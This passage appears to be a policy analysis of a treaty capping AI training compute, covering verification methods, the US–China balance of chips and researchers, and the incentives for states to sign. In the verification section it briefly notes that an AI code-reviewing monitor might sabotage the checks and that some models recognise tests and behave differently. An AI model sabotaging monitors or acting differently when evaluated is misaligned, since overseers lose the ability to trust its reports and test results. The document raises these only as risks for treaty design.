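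Scher would add lie detectors, although scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Violators would also be rare, so most of the people flagged could be innocent. Suppose 100 out of 20,000 researchers work on a covert project, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 80 violators and 1,990 innocent people, so only about one in 26 of those flagged would be guilty. A positive result could help investigators decide where to look next, as Scher suggests, but could not justify an accusation.

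**Search warrants and inspections** can produce stronger evidence, because researchers usually write down their ideas and record their experiments. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Inspectors also need to know which building to search.

Intelligence agencies could supply that information, but they might prefer not to. A government that learned of a rival's secret algorithm from a spy could report the violation, which might expose the spy, or it could quietly copy the algorithm. If it copied the algorithm, the other parties would not find out about it and would have no reason to lower the cap.

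### Looking at code and chips

Established organisations are easier to monitor because inspectors know where they are. Scher proposes that an AI system review all of their code, experiment logs and research documents. The system would report only possible violations to the inspectors, such as a new training algorithm, so the organisation could keep its other secrets. It would be difficult to prove that the system sees all the code and that nobody has fooled it. The system might also try to sabotage the checks.

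Human auditors could also work inside the organisations. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An auditor might notice unexplained meetings or missing staff, which a code review would miss, but neither could detect research done elsewhere. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is happening. Scher thinks this would be useless against a highly competent violator.

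Checks on declared chips could partly serve the purpose that missile test flights served in counting warheads. An inspector who reads the training code might notice a more efficient algorithm, which counting operations alone would miss. Scher therefore proposes that anyone training a model on monitored chips submit the code, which reviewers would compare with known methods. Scher and colleagues suggest a list of approved methods for the medium-sized training runs that their agreement allows.

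This check would make a secret algorithm much less useful. A covert project could discover the algorithm with a few hidden chips but could not openly apply it on the large monitored clusters. The project could still use it in a hidden data centre, or on the monitored clusters after the state left the treaty.

Inspectors could also monitor requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research. Many companies already scan requests for other kinds of misuse. But users can disguise their requests. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so monitoring gives strong assurance only if it covers almost all the chips that could run one.

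The last group of mechanisms would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. For example, a treaty could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and forbid models that score too highly on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that the model was harmless.

Governments could also classify important algorithms from the moment someone discovers them, as American law does with nuclear weapon designs. This would help keep the methods away from rogue groups, but it would also give a cheating state a respectable reason for secrecy. The AI Futures Project's Plan A instead calls for publishing nearly all research, at the risk that covert projects will use it.

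### Unexplained gains in capability

If a treaty freezes both compute and algorithms, new models should not be much better than old ones. Scher suggests testing new models for unexpected improvement, which could reveal secret research even if inspectors never found the laboratory.

Testing a model can't prove that its developer is hiding an algorithmic advance, though. Researchers are not good at predicting a model's capabilities from its compute, data and methods. Estimates of yearly progress in efficiency also vary widely, so an inspector would be unsure what score to expect. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. A surprising score would justify a closer look at the developer, but the cause might be better data or undeclared chips.

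The tests also miss any model that a state keeps to itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that even if a state submits a model, inspectors need to confirm that it is the one in use. The owner of a secret algorithm can gain money and prestige by releasing a much better model, but the release reveals that something has changed. Hiding the model avoids the test, but then the owner can use the advantage only in secret, for example in intelligence work or military planning.

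Evidence from people may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need few human experts, so there would be fewer people to interview or to report it. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and moral objections, but only on chips they knew about. Most AI research now needs both experts and compute, so investigators can look for either, but Scher writes that it will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at research.

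## Which states would gain?

A compute cap should help states that have good algorithms but little compute, and hurt states that have a lot of compute but weak algorithms. Few states fit either description closely.

### A model of the ranking

Some states have too little compute to reach a given cap. Each state therefore uses its own compute or the cap, whichever is smaller:

E = A × min(C, K)

As before, E is effective compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. C is the compute a state could put into one training run, and K is the cap. Suppose state X has 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1, while state Y has 1 unit of compute and an efficiency of 2.

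| Cap | Effective compute of X | Effective compute of Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

X loses its lead once the cap falls below 2, which is Y's compute multiplied by Y's advantage in efficiency. At a cap of 1, Y has twice the effective compute of X. Any lower cap reduces both states' effective compute by the same proportion, so Y has no competitive reason to want one.

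Differences in the pace of research then compound. If two states start level under a cap, and one improves its algorithms fourfold a year while the other improves its own threefold, the faster state is 2.4 times ahead after three years. Y starts with a twofold lead, so if it were the faster state, it would be 4.7 times ahead by then. Without a cap, and with X keeping ten times as much compute, Y would need more than five and a half years at the same rates to catch up.

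A lower cap would put more states on equal terms. Based on Scher and colleagues' timing for H100s, 1,000 of these chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so almost any state with a serious interest in AI could reach a cap at that level. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s nearly four months. A cap at that level would put the United States and China on equal terms, but most other states would still have too few chips to reach it.

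### Who has the compute?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China. All other countries have the remaining 18%. The world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

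*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports two independent April 2026 estimates of China's total computing power. One was made by adding up the chips from every known source, and the other by working backward from the compute that Chinese models seem to require. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

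Smuggling causes much of this uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

Counting the chips inside a country's borders can also mislead, because people can use many large systems remotely (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, much of it in the Malaysian state of Johor. Rented clusters tend to be large, so they make up about a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models.

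In November 2026 the United States began to require a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 760 H100s provide. This rule could seriously slow the growth of China's largest models. But it would hardly matter under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 760 H100s could finish the largest legal training run in about two weeks.

Without a cap, a state's rank may depend more on how much compute one laboratory can gather than on the national total, as CSIS argues. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about three times as many as China, but judged that China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. If so, the United States would lose less from a cap than the national totals suggest.

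More recent evidence points to a wider gap. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

The national shares imply that the United States has a sevenfold lead in compute. That would equal 1.8 years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or 1.1 years if it grows sixfold. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly puts the value of a tenfold compute lead at one to two years. A low cap on training would remove most of this advantage.

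### Who has the researchers?

The best recent count of AI researchers comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). Damien Ma and Binyi Yang tracked 10,280 people with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, or about 40% of all authors there. The table gives the results reported in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

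| | Took a first degree there | Work there now | Worked there in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57% | 41% | 27% |
| United States | 13% | 34% | 46% |

The balance was very different in 2019, when 59% of top researchers worked in the United States and 11% in China, according to an earlier count cited in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

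China overtook the United States mainly by training more researchers and keeping more of them. Between the two studies, the number of tracked researchers with a Chinese first degree rose from 1,460 to 5,903, and the share who stayed in China rose from 57% to 69%, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. The number of tracked researchers in the United States also rose, from about 1,460 in 2022 to about 3,500 in 2025 based on the reported shares, though part of that increase comes from a larger sample.

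Counts of conference papers probably overstate China's research strength. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need such papers for promotion, while the best American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that publish little. This is a serious problem for estimating who would win a secret race, because the counts are most likely to miss people who already do secret work.

The counts, taken at face value, put China 17% ahead of the United States, with 4,100 tracked researchers to 3,500. The effect on efficiency depends on how progress scales with the number of researchers. Suppose the American researchers improve efficiency threefold a year, and that the yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to the number of researchers. China would then improve efficiency 3.6-fold a year and, from an equal start, its algorithms would be 1.8 times as efficient as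 American ones after three years. If researchers often duplicate each other's work, so that progress depends on the square root of their number, China's algorithms would be only 1.3 times as efficient.

To improve its algorithms fourfold a year while a rival improves threefold, a state would need 26% more researchers than the rival under the first assumption and 59% more under the second. China's measured lead in researchers is smaller than either figure. China would gain from a low cap mostly because the cap would remove its sevenfold disadvantage in compute, and it would gain this way even if the two countries' algorithms stayed equally good.

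### Placing the other states

The Economist also counted NeurIPS 2025 first authors by the country where they work. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reprints the ten largest totals. The table combines these totals with shares of compute from Epoch AI, and the last column applies the model to a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| State | Share of AI compute | First authors | Effect of a low training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
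| United States | 72% | 1,810 | Loses its lead in compute but keeps a large research workforce |
| China | about 10% | 2,152 | Loses its main disadvantage |
| United Kingdom | part of the other 18% | 230 | Draws level in compute, with far fewer researchers than the leaders |
| Canada | part of the other 18% | 140 | As for the United Kingdom |
| France | part of the other 18% | 103 | As for the United Kingdom |
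| Israel | part of the other 18% | 76 | As for the United Kingdom, on a smaller scale |
| India | part of the other 18% | 28 | Draws level in compute, but most of its researchers are abroad |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | part of the other 18% | 38 | Lose much of the benefit of buying chips |

The Gulf states come closest to having many chips but few researchers, although they are still building up their compute and need American permission to do it. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates received its first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, after assuring the American government that they would not fall into the wrong hands. A low training cap would make a large stock of such chips much less useful for competing at the frontier. A Gulf government could spend its chip money on foreign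 researchers instead, but it would start with very few of its own.

India trained 411 of the researchers in the Carnegie study, but Hindustan Times reports that only 10% of them still work there. India would gain a lot if the other 370 or so returned. A compute cap would remove one reason for them to stay away, because Indian laboratories could then train models as large as anyone else's, but pay and working conditions would still matter.

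The United Kingdom, Canada, France and Israel look well placed to gain because they have respected researchers and few chips. But Europe's position, at least, is slipping. Oxford and ETH Zurich are no longer among the top employers in the Carnegie ranking, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

How much these four states gain depends heavily on whether research stays open. If it does, a low cap gives British developers the same effective compute as American ones. If research becomes secret, each state has to rely on its own researchers, and the United Kingdom has about 13% as many first authors as the United States. With no leaks at all, it would fall behind by a factor of about eight in three years under the square-root assumption, or about eighteen if progress were proportional to the number of researchers.

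Leaks would keep the real gap smaller. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a ten-month delay, like the one for o1, would leave a state behind by a factor of only 2.5. But the middle powers would still lose much of what they had gained from the cap if there were a hidden race.

Countries other than the United States and China could pool their researchers. The Economist counted about 1,800 first authors in those countries, almost exactly as many as in the United States. A coalition of all these countries could in principle keep up, but dozens of governments would have to share its secrets without leaking them.

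### Is the contrast between talent and chips real?

The United States has 72% of the compute and 31% of the first authors. China has 10% and 37%, and the rest of the world has 18% and 31%. By these measures, almost every other country has more researchers relative to its compute than the United States does. A cap would therefore narrow the American lead over most of the world, rather than lift a few talented states above a few wealthy ones.

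The United States would remain a leading research power under a cap if its researchers stayed. In the Carnegie sample, 34% of researchers working in the United States took their first degree there, compared with 97% of those working in China. About 35% of authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, according to The Economist.

Applied to the Carnegie total, that is about 1,225 people. Suppose some of them moved to China:

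| Movement of Chinese-trained researchers out of the United States | Ratio of researchers in China to researchers in the United States |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| 13% leave, 10% of them all going to China and 3% elsewhere | 1.3 |
| Half go to China | 1.6 |
| All go to China | 2.3 |

The second row is based on recent experience. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 top researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. Researchers who have settled in the United States mostly stay, even when its relations with China are bad.

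Attracting new arrivals is a bigger worry for the United States, because more Chinese graduates now choose to stay in China rather than go abroad. According to InfoCom, Damien Ma told an interviewer that pay in China had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. Strong Chinese employers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also give graduates a reason to stay.

A cap could speed up this movement. Many researchers went to the United States because its laboratories could run the largest experiments, and a low cap would rule those experiments out. Commercial salaries might also fall if companies could not sell stronger models. Governments would then have more reason to hold on to people whose knowledge had become a military asset. The United States already restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers. China has adopted rules that can bar citizens from leaving for months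 or years if they break export controls and endanger industrial or technological security.

Talent and compute are also hard to separate because researchers learn from the machines they use. Someone who has worked on runs of 10²⁶ FLOP knows which promising methods failed at that size. That knowledge would become more valuable under a low cap because nobody could legally repeat the experiments. Much of it would be held by people in American companies. Other skills, such as keeping 100,000 chips working together, would lose value if no legal run needed more than 1,000.

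DeepSeek shows that a state can build strong teams mostly at home. According to the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, 53.5% of DeepSeek's researchers with known affiliations have spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. But the 80 with some American affiliation are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. Experience at American institutions may have helped them, or those institutions may have picked people who were already exceptional. Either way, some of China's talent spent part of their careers in the United States, the country with the most compute.

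### When AI systems do the research

So far the model treats researchers and chips as separate resources. This assumption fails when AI systems do research, because they run on chips. A state could then turn compute into research labour, so compute would help it even under a cap on training.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes a version of this argument in *2028* (2026) against the idea that scarce compute will push Chinese laboratories ahead in algorithms. It says more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find more improvements. The effect gets stronger as AI models do more of the research themselves, and "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage".

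Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. This shows that a model can multiply the output of some expert work. It is weak evidence about AI research, where it is often much harder to tell whether an idea is good than whether a bug is real. The figure also comes from the company that sells the model.

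The same paper argues for tighter export controls, which would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. Its forecast of a 12-to-24-month American lead depends on governments adopting those controls, and describes a world without a cap, where better algorithms go into ever larger models, which then do better research. A training cap would break this loop by stopping models from getting larger, but the state with more chips could still run more copies of its existing models.

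A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave nearly all existing compute free for this. If the American stock is about 12 million H100-equivalents, it would take under 90 seconds to perform 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese stock, at a tenth of the world total, would take about ten minutes. No developer could spread a single run over every chip in a country, but the comparison shows how little of either stock legal training runs would use.

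Most of this compute is outside the leading laboratories today. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Those companies need many of their chips for customers, but in an emergency the American government could direct the chips toward research.

Even a modest contribution from AI systems can have a large effect on the balance. There are 3,500 tracked researchers in the United States and 4,100 in China. Suppose both countries have equally good models and put the same share of their chips into research, and AI labour can fully replace human labour. With 72% of the world's compute against China's 10%, the United States gets 7.2 times as much AI labour.

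| AI labour in the United States, in researcher-equivalents | Total in the United States | Total in China | China's total as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 | 4,100 | 117% |
| 700 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 100% |
| 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,600 | 66% |
| 35,000 | 38,500 | 9,000 | 23% |

China's lead in researchers disappears once AI systems add one-fifth to the American research workforce. If the AI systems do ten times as much work as the human researchers, the American advantage in research approaches the country's old advantage in compute. The United States can then use the extra research to build a lead in algorithms, which will give it a better model from each capped training run.

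The assumption that AI can replace human labour favours the United States. If people still have to choose the questions or judge the results, thousands of extra AI workers may spend much of their time waiting for human decisions, and China's larger human workforce would keep some of its value. Progress might also be limited by the number of experiments rather than the number of workers, as it would be if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute were low. But the United States also has more chips for experiments, so this shortage would hurt China more under a cap that limits only the size of each run.

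The assumption of equally good models also matters. Anthropic judges the best American systems to be at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it says such estimates are uncertain. If a treaty let everyone keep the models they had when it took effect, the leading state would start under the cap with better AI systems for doing research, as well as more of them. China could narrow the gap in quality by stealing models or training on their outputs, but it would still need chips to run the resulting models.

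A state like Y in the first example would therefore gain much less from a training cap than the simple model predicts, and might gain nothing. It would do better under a hardware cap that also limited how many AI systems a rival could run. The Gulf states would have the opposite interest, because a country with large data centres and a few dozen experts could use AI systems to do far more research than its human workforce allows. It would still need the United States to keep supplying chips and a developer to let it run a capable enough model.

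## Which states would sign?

A government has reason to sign a compute cap if it expects to do better under the cap than in an open race. It has to weigh its rank among its rivals against the risk that someone's AI causes a catastrophe that affects every country, including the leader in the race.

### The signing condition

Suppose a government values its country's survival at S, its rank in AI at r, and the burdens of a treaty, such as inspections and lost business, at c. Let p be the chance of a shared catastrophe in an open race and q the chance under the cap. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the government should sign when

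(1 − q) × (S + r under the cap − c) > (1 − p) × (S + r in an open race)

In the table, S is 100 and c is 5. The values for rank are illustrative, but they follow the pattern of the previous section, in which a low cap helps states with talent and hurts states with chips. The last two columns give the smallest p at which each type of state would sign.

| Type of state | Value of rank in an open race | Value of rank under the cap | Risk needed if the cap removes all of it | Risk needed if the cap removes half |
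|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in talent and compute | 30 | 20 | 11.5% | 21% |
| Rich in talent only | 10 | 20 | none | none |
| Rich in compute only | 15 | 5 | 13% | 23% |
| Rich in neither | 0 | 0 | 5% | 9.5% |

Only the state with talent and few chips would sign for the sake of its rank, while the others would sign only out of fear of AI. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They argue that no government should accept this, since the nuclear industry already guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. With the numbers used here, a 10% risk isn't quite enough to make the state rich in both talent and chips sign. If that state cared half as much about rank, a risk of 8.7% would be enough, so it would sign.

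The prospect of a hidden race makes signing less attractive, because the cap removes less of the danger if some parties keep improving their algorithms in secret. The last column shows that a government would then need to be nearly twice as worried before it signed.

The condition also assumes that a state's signature decides whether the race goes on. That is roughly true of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would give perhaps a couple of years. A small state's signature would hardly change the risk. If the United States and China sign, the small state is safer whether it joins or not, and by staying out it avoids the burdens of the treaty. Fear might therefore persuade those two to sign, but most other states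 would need a different reason.

### The American choice between a lead and a deal

The American case against a cap is that the United States is ahead and can extend its lead. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic urges the government to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. In the scenario it prefers, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules for AI. It fears that without such a lead, the Chinese Communist Party would use AI for automated repression and military advantage. A low training cap would give up the compute advantage behind this lead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their proposed agreement.

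However, most of that lead doesn't exist yet. Anthropic put the American advantage in May 2026 at several months, which is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate. By signing, the United States would mainly give up the prospect of a longer lead, which depends on whether the controls work. That loss is probably growing, because the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips and on foreign data centres in November.

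Anthropic's argument is partly about safety. It says that when American and Chinese laboratories are close competitors, companies feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A mutual cap is meant to relieve the same pressure by slowing both sides down. Anthropic favours talks with China on safety but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. But a bigger lead would give the United States more to lose by signing, so it would have less interest in a deal even as its bargaining position improved.

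In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved partway toward supporting a slowdown. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

President Donald Trump, by contrast, told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He described the technology as almost completely good. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In terms of the signing condition, this government values rank highly and sees little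 risk of catastrophe.

### Would a tie suit China?

Plan A, the slowdown proposed by the AI Futures Project, depends on China's consent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, explains why the planners expect China to agree. They think China's leaders share American worries that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and possibly threatening human survival. They also think China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

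Chinese statements fit the first reason fairly well. In the summer of 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that the *People's Daily* described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. These statements show an interest in safety and in talks, but they fall far short of consent to a limit on training.

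The second reason is harder to check because Chinese officials don't say that China is losing. When American intelligence agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. But a government in China's position would have good reason to say this whether or not it was true. Anthropic, which has its own interest in showing that the export controls hurt China, reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry about falling further behind for lack of compute. It suspects that officials play down the controls to influence American policy.

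*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) is less central to the thinking of China's leading developers, and that China treats AI as a means to other ends, such as economic growth. A government that isn't racing toward superintelligence would gain less from a tie in that race. It would also lose less under a cap, since it could keep using permitted models throughout its economy.

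China might also fear that a cap would make the American lead permanent. In September 2026, its commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Xi had said in July that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He could make the same complaint about a treaty that held each country to the position it had at signing.

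Whether a cap produces a tie depends on its terms. Under Plan A, both countries raise the ceiling on capabilities at the same rate, and everyone in the world can use the resulting AI systems, so China catches up. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict research but leave existing AI in use. If the best American models were six months ahead when it took effect, they would stay ahead, and Chinese developers would have almost no legal way to close the gap. China would still be better off than if the gap grew to two years. But its only way to overtake the United States would be to break the treaty, for example by improving its algorithms in secret.

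A falling cap without research restrictions would suit China better, because its researchers could legally look for better algorithms and China could benefit from them, at least until the parties lowered the cap to compensate.

### Is there a deal that both would accept?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are also the most likely to put off Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. He adds that a common danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds or who inspects military sites.

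The signing condition shows when this conflict rules out a deal. Suppose the United States has the first row of the earlier table and China the second, so their ranks are worth 30 and 10 points in an open race. Suppose also that the cap removes all the risk and that the treaty can divide the same 40 points in any way, for instance through rules on how many chips each side may run or which existing models it may keep.

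| Governments that see a 10% risk of catastrophe | Least the United States would accept for itself | Most China would let the United States have |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35 | 25 |
| Only the United States | 22 | 25 |
| Only China | 35 | 36 |
| Both | 22 | 36 |

If neither government is afraid, no division satisfies both, and Friedman's objection holds. If both see a 10% risk, many divisions would work, though an equal split of 20 points each would fall slightly short of the American minimum. By this reckoning, any shared risk estimate above about 4% makes some deal possible.

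The table also shows that the more frightened side gets the worse terms. The United States has to accept something close to equality if it is the only one worried, but keeps nearly everything if only China is worried. Each government therefore has an incentive to seem less afraid than it is, so calm public statements are weak evidence about the prospects for a deal.

### Talent without chips

A low cap would help Britain, Canada, France and Israel much less if research became secret. Suppose secrecy reduces the value of such a state's rank under the cap from 20 points to 8. That state would no longer sign for its rank alone, and would sign only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was at least 6.4%.

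These states would also have little say. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would initially sit on the governing council, which could later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI. According to Axios, Plan A recommends a deal between "all major world powers". But *Introducing Plan A* describes the other countries as observers with almost no vote. They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The essay calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI.

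That judgement makes sense if compute is what matters, but it's a serious mistake if the cap makes algorithms more important. Nearly a third of the first authors counted in the last section work outside the United States and China. Their governments would have to let inspectors interview these people and follow their careers, under rules that two other countries had written.

Smaller countries would also find monitoring expensive relative to their economies. In a post defending the agreement by Scher and colleagues, MIRI expects these countries to be the most hesitant to join for this reason. It suggests that wealthier members share the costs and give others access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses.

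States that control part of the chip supply chain have more bargaining power. MIRI counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the countries whose participation is necessary. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Such a state could refuse to cooperate until it got a seat on the council. Britain and Canada could not use their researchers this way, because researchers can move abroad. Even control of the supply chain has limits. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the United States drew the Netherlands and Japan into its chip export controls against their wishes.

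Middle powers might still prefer a treaty to being left uninformed about AI progress. *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that as leading American companies keep their best systems to themselves, even allied governments will find it harder to tell how close anyone is to general intelligence. Inspection reports shared under a treaty would help them judge this. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global rules on AI was an "enormous risk" and that it was past time to develop international frameworks.

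Other middle powers are moving closer to the United States. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The partners include Britain, Israel, India, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. An alliance with the leader improves a state's position in an open race, particularly if it brings access to chips and models, so the state would gain less from a cap.

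### States that stay outside

A country that stays out of a treaty could benefit if the treaty slows everyone else down. MIRI expects companies in such countries to undercut competitors who pay to comply, and to push closer to superintelligence because they would collect the profits without having to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Companies in other countries that had not yet joined would notice this and lobby their governments to stay out too.

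Researchers may also leave for countries where their work is legal, and even a handful could make a large difference to a small programme. This matters even more under a compute cap, because an expert can take a method abroad without any chips. A signatory could also move forbidden research to a friendly country outside the treaty and deny any involvement. If that country published its discoveries, covert projects everywhere could use them, and the coalition would have to lower its cap.

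MIRI's answer is for signatories to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. Someone who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest, and former AI developers could get paid positions in safer research. These measures would deter people with families and careers at home more than people who never planned to return.

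The coalition's main protection is its control of chips. MIRI acknowledges that an outsider's algorithmic progress could in the extreme case cancel the coalition's compute advantage. It judges that a rogue state with little compute would need "many years" of research, but doesn't give a calculation. As a rough check, suppose an outsider wants to match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs at the start of 2026. The table shows how long its algorithms would have to improve before it could match that model with one year of training.

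| Outsider's chips | Wait at 1.5x a year | Wait at 3x a year | Wait at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 14 years | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 8.5 years | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.9 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

So MIRI's judgement is reasonable for a state with a few hundred chips, particularly since a small group of researchers cut off from the rest of the field would probably make slower progress than the field has so far. It doesn't hold for a state with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues give a shorter estimate, that the next closest actor might catch up in a couple of years, but they assume no global enforcement. The difference between the estimates shows how important it is to bring in every country with a large stock of chips and cut off supplies to the rest. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and an outsider might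 need far more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

The coalition would also put pressure on states that stayed out. MIRI proposes bans on importing AI services from non-members, then sanctions, cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, the seizure or destruction of hardware. A member that withdrew would have twelve months to help neutralise its own computing clusters and would still face such measures if it raced for superintelligence. These threats would make some reluctant states join, but the difficulty of leaving might deter a government that was unsure about the treaty.

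MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as precedents, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Sanctions would hold back an AI programme more easily as long as it needed large numbers of imported chips. Better algorithms would gradually remove that advantage by reducing the number required.

### What governments have agreed so far

No government has agreed to a compute cap, and no recent agreement or call for restraint amounts to one. In September 2026, Trump and Xi announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,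 2026). The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. An agreement about military decisions doesn't limit the size of the models either country can train.

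The White House accord that Trump and six American technology companies signed in September is domestic and voluntary. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards.

These steps could still help a later treaty. Officials who compare testing methods and report incidents to each other may come to agree on how large the risk is, and the signing condition depends heavily on that estimate. But the United States is also using compute controls against China while the two countries talk. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department announced its latest limits three days before Trump met Xi. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.

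## How far would signatories trust one another?

States can keep a treaty without trusting each other if each can check what the others do. Astral Codex Ten calls such an agreement "trustless", meaning that it is safe to join even if the other side tries as hard as it can to cheat. A limit on chips can come close to this standard because inspectors can count chips. A tightening compute cap is harder to make trustless. To decide how far to lower the cap, the parties need to know how efficient everyone's algorithms are, but each government knows only its own.

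### Setting the cap on a rival's word

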